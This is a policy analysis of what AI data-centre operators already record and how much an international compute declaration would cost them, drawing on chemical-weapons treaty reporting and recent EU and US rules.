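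The September 2024 proposal would have kept companies' answers confidential under the Defense Production Act, unless the President decided that secrecy was contrary to the national defence. An American law could not bind other governments to keep an international declaration confidential. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that states might have to reveal sensitive data centre locations, and that companies may fear spies and saboteurs. Those worries are strongest for sites that nobody has yet found from the air.

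If only a few companies have to declare, the total national cost of compliance stays small, but declaring could still harm those companies. For a hyperscaler, what information it has to disclose and who can read it matter far more than the hours spent preparing the declaration.

### What a threshold can miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security had noted that virtually every model in use fell below its threshold, but it expected models to reach it as the technology advanced. Better algorithms have instead let Anthropic build stronger models without reaching the threshold.

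How much a company must declare depends on whether the rule applies to each training run or to the company as a whole. If each run needs its own declaration, most of these models would not have to be declared. Under the September 2024 proposal, a single run above the threshold would have led the bureau to ask about all of a company's work on models with dangerous abilities, so a lab with one very large model might have had to describe its smaller ones too. A lab that kept every run below 10²⁶ and owned no large cluster would have had nothing to report.

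Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes its training is more efficient and more of its models fall between the two thresholds, although he has no access to the competitors' training data. He also wants rules to take account of what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic deserves some credit for supporting a rule that it expects to burden it more than most of its rivals.

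In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for plans to base an international agreement on counting chips, because computing that nobody monitors might soon be enough for a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that saying "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Both points are fair, since Kaplan's statement shows that a model can be near the frontier without reaching the threshold, but not that the most capable models take little computing to train.

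A developer could also spread one training run over many clusters, each too small to require a declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes this as a growing problem for inspectors looking for hidden data centres, and suggests relying more on whistleblowers and on tracking chips as they change hands.

Lowering the threshold would catch more models, but also smaller companies. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H100 chips need about a month to reach 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 chips need the same time to reach 10²⁵. A developer could rent 10,000 chips for a month without owning a data centre, so the lower threshold would bring in companies that are not on any list of large sites.

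## How much of an AI declaration could come from data operators already record?

An operator of AI data centres could fill in most of a declaration about its hardware from records it already keeps. Declaring its training runs would take more work, because the figures are spread over several logs and a cloud company often cannot tell what its customers do with the chips they rent. Chemical companies were in a similar position in the early 1990s. They kept production records and sent the government many environmental reports, but those reports did not contain the information the treaty required.

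### Why the existing chemical reports did not fit

American officials hoped to build on the reports companies already filed. In a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, *Domestic Reporting Requirements for Chemical Industry*, Anders (1992) compared those reports with the draft treaty and found that no single federal agency collected all the information the treaty would require.

The closest match was an inventory of more than 60,000 chemicals that the Environmental Protection Agency kept under the Toxic Substances Control Act. But companies updated their production figures only every four years, and the 1990 update left out three Schedule 3 chemicals. The International Trade Commission surveyed producers every year but did not cover all the treaty's chemicals. No agency collected data on the production capacity of individual plants.

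The Office of Technology Assessment came to the same conclusion in 1993. One report it examined was the Toxic Release Inventory, an annual filing on 317 toxic chemicals. A factory that processed one of them had to report it only if the amount reached 25,000 pounds, or about 11 tonnes, a year. The ink manufacturer that blends five tonnes of thiodiglycol a year is above the treaty's one-tonne threshold, but it would have been exempt from the inventory even if thiodiglycol had been on the list. The inventory covered what a factory released or sent away as waste, not what it produced. It was also due on 1 July, four months after American companies' current deadline for treaty declarations.

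The same word could mean different things in the treaty and in the United States. The treaty distinguishes "processing", which leaves a chemical unchanged, from "consumption", which turns it into another chemical, but the American definition of processing did not make that distinction clearly.

The regulatory laws also did not let the government pass companies' data to an international organisation, so Congress would have had to amend several of them. If a company had marked its data as confidential, often only the agency that collected the data could use it.

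The Commerce Department still cited both studies in its 2025 *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* to explain why it could not "piggyback" on other reports. The studies describe reports from more than thirty years ago, so they are weaker evidence about today's reports.

A company's internal records were a better source than its filings. Large companies already tracked production with computerised accounts that linked their plants to stock and trade records. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that even these data differed from what the treaty required, and expected companies to write new software to produce figures faster and in more detail. The largest companies still expected no significant increase in staff. Most of the work was finding and converting figures, and the official estimates also assigned nearly all the time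 for a declaration to these tasks.

### What a data centre records

A data centre operator has an inventory of its chips, readings from power meters, and logs of network traffic. Scheduling software, which assigns jobs to chips, records who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. A cloud company also has its customers' bills.

The chips produce telemetry, the data that equipment records automatically. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Software can collect them once a second without measurably slowing the chip.

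That produces a lot of data. A cluster of 100,000 chips would generate

100,000 × 9 × 86,400 = about 78 billion readings a day.

An operator may have no business reason to keep all of this telemetry for a year, let alone the five years that American chemical companies must keep their supporting documents. A rule that relied on telemetry would have to specify what to store and for how long.

The table shows how much of a declaration these records could supply. This is inferred from the kinds of records operators have, not from a survey of them.

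| Declared item | Main records | Lab using its own cluster | Cloud company renting out chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Property and asset records | Available | Available |
| Number of chips | Chip inventory | Available, but may need converting to a common unit | Available, but may need converting to a common unit |
| Power capacity | Design documents, power meters | Available | Available |
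| Large training runs | Training settings, scheduler logs | Needs processing | Bills can rule out a large run; confirming one needs telemetry or the customer's help |
| Customer | Contracts and bills | Usually the lab itself | Name available; ultimate owner needs research |
| Purpose | Project plans | Needs a written answer from staff | Usually not available |

### Location, chips and power

Operators could mostly look up the hardware items, provided that the rule defines them clearly. Power capacity, for example, could mean the manufacturer's rating or the measured peak. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a test in which servers with Nvidia H100 chips drew at most 8.4 kilowatts each, although the manufacturer rated them at 10.2. A site with 10,000 such servers would have a capacity of 102 megawatts by the manufacturer's rating but 84 by measured peak. If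 the threshold were 100 megawatts, the site would have to declare only under the first definition. The operator has both numbers and would only need to know which one to use.

Chip counts need similar care. Companies own several generations of chips with very different speeds, and some chips will be in storage or awaiting repair on the day of the count. A company that leases part of someone else's building may know how many chips it has there but not the power capacity of the whole site. An operator can at least give each chip a serial number and use it to find the chip again.

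### Training runs in a lab's own cluster

A lab can calculate the size of a training run from the model itself. For each token (a small piece of text), training takes about two operations per parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, to produce an output. It takes about four more to work out how to adjust the model. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about

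6 × 10¹² × 17 × 10¹² = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations,

just above the threshold in the American proposal of September 2024. An engineer who has the training settings could do this calculation in minutes.

It is also possible to estimate the size of a run from the hardware, but the result is less certain. Suppose a lab uses 50,000 H100 chips for 60 days. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they perform

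50,000 × 5,184,000 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 = 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations.

At 35 per cent, the total is 0.91 × 10²⁶ and the lab has nothing to declare. The chip's utilisation reading does not resolve this, because it measures the share of time the chip was busy and can be close to 100 per cent while the chip performs less than half the operations it is capable of.

The harder part is deciding which jobs belong to a run. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* describes 880,000 job records from the Shanghai AI Lab covering six months of 2023, or about 4,800 a day. Staff could easily filter out the small jobs, but a long run can stop and restart many times after faults, and they would have to identify all the jobs that made it up. They would also need to know whether to include abandoned attempts and later rounds of training on the same model. If the rule didn't specify this, two labs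 could do the same work and declare different totals.

Planned runs would be harder to declare than past ones. The Office of Technology Assessment expected small manufacturers of custom chemicals to amend their forecasts often, because they could not predict their orders for the coming year. An AI lab that changes its research plans every few weeks would have the same trouble, and it could not take its forecasts from its job logs, which cover only past runs.

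### What a cloud company can tell about its customers

A customer that rents chips usually brings its own software, so the cloud company may know neither the number of parameters nor the number of tokens. It does know how many chips it rented out and for how long, and this is enough to rule out most customers. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs at least

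10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) = about 14 million chip-hours,

or roughly 20,000 chips for a month. A customer that rented less than this from one company cannot have completed such a run on those chips. The company could find the few customers above the limit by sorting its bills.

For those few, the bill does not show whether the chips trained a model or answered users' questions. A customer could also divide its work between several cloud companies, so that each saw only part of it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies add up the computing they provide to each customer from allocation logs, bills and usage data. It describes such audits as relatively invasive and suggests limiting them to customers above a threshold in high-risk countries. To catch customers that divide their work, the cloud companies would probably need a new shared platform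 for exchanging this information. No estimate based on one company's records includes the cost of that platform.

Telemetry can often separate training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari tested 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from laptops to data centres, and their software classified the work correctly 98.2 per cent of the time. It mistook other work for training in about 3 per cent of the 30-second periods it examined. If 10,000 chips were all answering users' questions, about 300 of them might look like training at any moment. Such scattered errors would matter little in identifying a very large run, because thousands of chips would show the same pattern for weeks. Ordinary work that consistently resembled training would be a bigger problem.

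The experiments used at most eight chips at once, so they are not direct evidence about clusters of 100,000. Large runs may be easier to recognise than small ones, because the chips have to exchange data in distinctive patterns. The precision of a job's arithmetic is less helpful for telling training from answering questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that developers sometimes train large models in the low-precision arithmetic usually associated with answering questions.

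Power use is another source of evidence. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, while the power used to answer questions varies randomly. Training can also make a whole site's power drop to between 20 and 25 per cent of its maximum within seconds and recover just as fast. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a method for spotting training in the power use of a whole data centre, but tests it only on simulated data, so it may work less well at real sites.

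Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200 chip. They used their own probe because the chip's own readings pass through software that the chip's owner controls. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished between training, answering questions and work unrelated to AI with 97 per cent accuracy.

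This matters more for inspections than for declarations. A cloud company that checks its customers can trust its own telemetry, because a customer does not normally control the underlying machine. An honest lab can also use its own readings. But an inspector who doubts the lab's honesty would need tamper-resistant chips or external probes. Gargiulo and Kulp expect probes to require physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring, which would cost far more than a declaration.

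None of these methods reveals a customer's purpose. A chip that trains a model to discover drugs may look just like one that trains a chatbot. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that checking what customers run on rented hardware might require advances in confidential computing, which processes data without exposing it to the machine's owner. It also reports an objection that even identity checks on cloud customers conflict with privacy rules. The simplest solution would be to ask the largest customers what they are doing, or to require them to declare it. The cloud company would then only need to report who they are.

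### Reports that operators already have to make

Large data centres in the European Union already report some of the hardware items. The 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a more detailed 2024 regulation require centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report that power every year, along with their energy use, floor area, water use and data traffic. The threshold is 1/200 of 100 megawatts, so almost any European site in an AI declaration should have these figures ready.

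Operators' energy reports would not be enough for an AI declaration, because they do not list AI chips, training runs or customers, and a conventional data centre can use as much power as one full of AI chips. The European Commission also has to keep the figures for individual sites confidential and publishes only totals. An AI agreement might therefore face the same obstacle as the chemical treaty, because a government could hold useful data but not be allowed to share them. The operator could still send its own copy of the figures to someone else.

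The EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market to document the computing used to train them, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. If the training computing passes 10²⁵ operations, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. A frontier lab that sells in Europe therefore already has to do much of the calculation needed to declare its largest runs. But the documentation covers models rather than clusters, and it may leave out models that a lab uses only internally and never puts on the European market. The Act's list of required information also does not specifically include the location of the chips.

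In the United States, the licensing rule of November 2026 makes some operators check whether their customers have links to China and certain other countries. It applies even if only a customer's ultimate parent company is based there, once the data centre provides that customer with significant computing. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the arithmetic. For an H100, that gives

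1,000 × 16 = 16,000 or 2,000 × 8 = 16,000,

so the result is the same in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. The unit avoids the ambiguity in the 2024 proposal for clusters, and would also be a convenient way to add up different chips in a declaration. The licensing threshold is equal to 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s, compared with 50,000 or 100,000 under the earlier proposal.

An operator has to connect records of who owns each customer, how many chips the customer uses, and which sites are linked to know whether it needs a licence. It must also watch for changes, because a customer may grow or get a new parent company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires "robust due diligence" on customers' direct and indirect owners. Data centres that already served companies from the listed countries at this scale have 90 days from 19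 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

This is new work for cloud companies. The bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export law therefore gave companies little reason to trace who ultimately owned the customers using their chips remotely. An earlier rule, in force since 15 January 2026, had begun to change this for chips sold to China. Exporters who want the bureau to consider such sales case by case must certify that they check their customers and have safeguards on remote access, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

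The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, so an operator that relies on this exemption will need some evidence of what its customer runs. But the rule does not produce a full list of customers. Once an operator knows that a customer's ultimate parent is American, it has no reason under this control to find out how the customer uses the chips.

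The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Some hyperscalers may therefore soon have official paperwork for their chips in those countries but not for the same kinds of chips in the United States.

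Together, the European and American duties cover much of what a declaration might include. The energy reports cover buildings, the AI Act covers models on the market, and the November rule covers customers with certain owners. A company subject to all three would still have to combine the information and fill the gaps from its own records.

### An illustrative estimate

The following calculation is an illustration, not an official estimate or a cost that any company has reported. It assumes that the eight largest owners and users of AI chips make yearly declarations covering 100 sites in total. Epoch AI has found about 100 large sites, although other companies own some of them.

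In the low case, staff export everything from existing records. Each site takes 5.3 hours, the Commerce Department's figure for a UDOC declaration, and each company's summary of its training runs takes 11.9 hours, the department's figure for a Schedule 2 declaration. All staff time costs $56.52 an hour, the department's rate.

In the high case, each site takes a full working week. Staff also have to trace ten training runs at each of five labs and 25 large customers at each of four cloud companies, which makes 150 cases. Each case takes two working weeks, and lawyers at each of the eight companies spend 200 hours reviewing the result. All of this time costs $150 an hour.

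| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 100 × 5.3 = 530 hours | 100 × 40 = 4,000 hours |
| Company summaries | 8 × 11.9 = 95 hours | Included in tracing |
| Tracing runs and customers | None | 150 × 80 = 12,000 hours |
| Legal review | None | 8 × 200 = 1,600 hours |
| Total time | 625 hours | 17,600 hours |
| Hourly rate | $56.52 | $150 |
| Total cost | About $35,000 | $2,640,000 |
| Average per company | About $4,400 | $330,000 |

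The high case costs about 75 times as much as the low case, mostly because it involves 28 times as many hours. Its hourly rate is less than three times as high. The US government's estimate of 5,000 hours for its September 2024 proposal falls between the two cases, although the proposal covered more companies and broader questions.

Tracing affects the cost most. Adding only tracing to the low case raises the cost from about $35,000 to about $714,000. In the same case, raising only the time for each site to 40 hours brings the cost to $231,000, and raising only the hourly rate to $150 brings it to $94,000. Without tracing, the high case would cost $840,000 instead of $2.64 million.

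Two weeks per case is a guess, and the true figure probably varies a lot. A lab that keeps good notes on its own runs might need a day. A cloud company that has to question a customer, wait for a reply and have its lawyers check the contract could need much longer than two weeks. The $150 hourly rate is also low for outside lawyers. If the legal review cost $500 an hour, the high case would rise to $3.2 million.

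Sites would take more time than tracing if the rule set a much lower threshold. With 1,200 sites instead of 100, the high case would include 48,000 hours for sites, costing $7.2 million. But small sites should need less than a week each, particularly if one company runs many of them with the same inventory software. At 5.3 hours each, the 1,200 sites would take only 6,360 hours, about half the high case's time for tracing.
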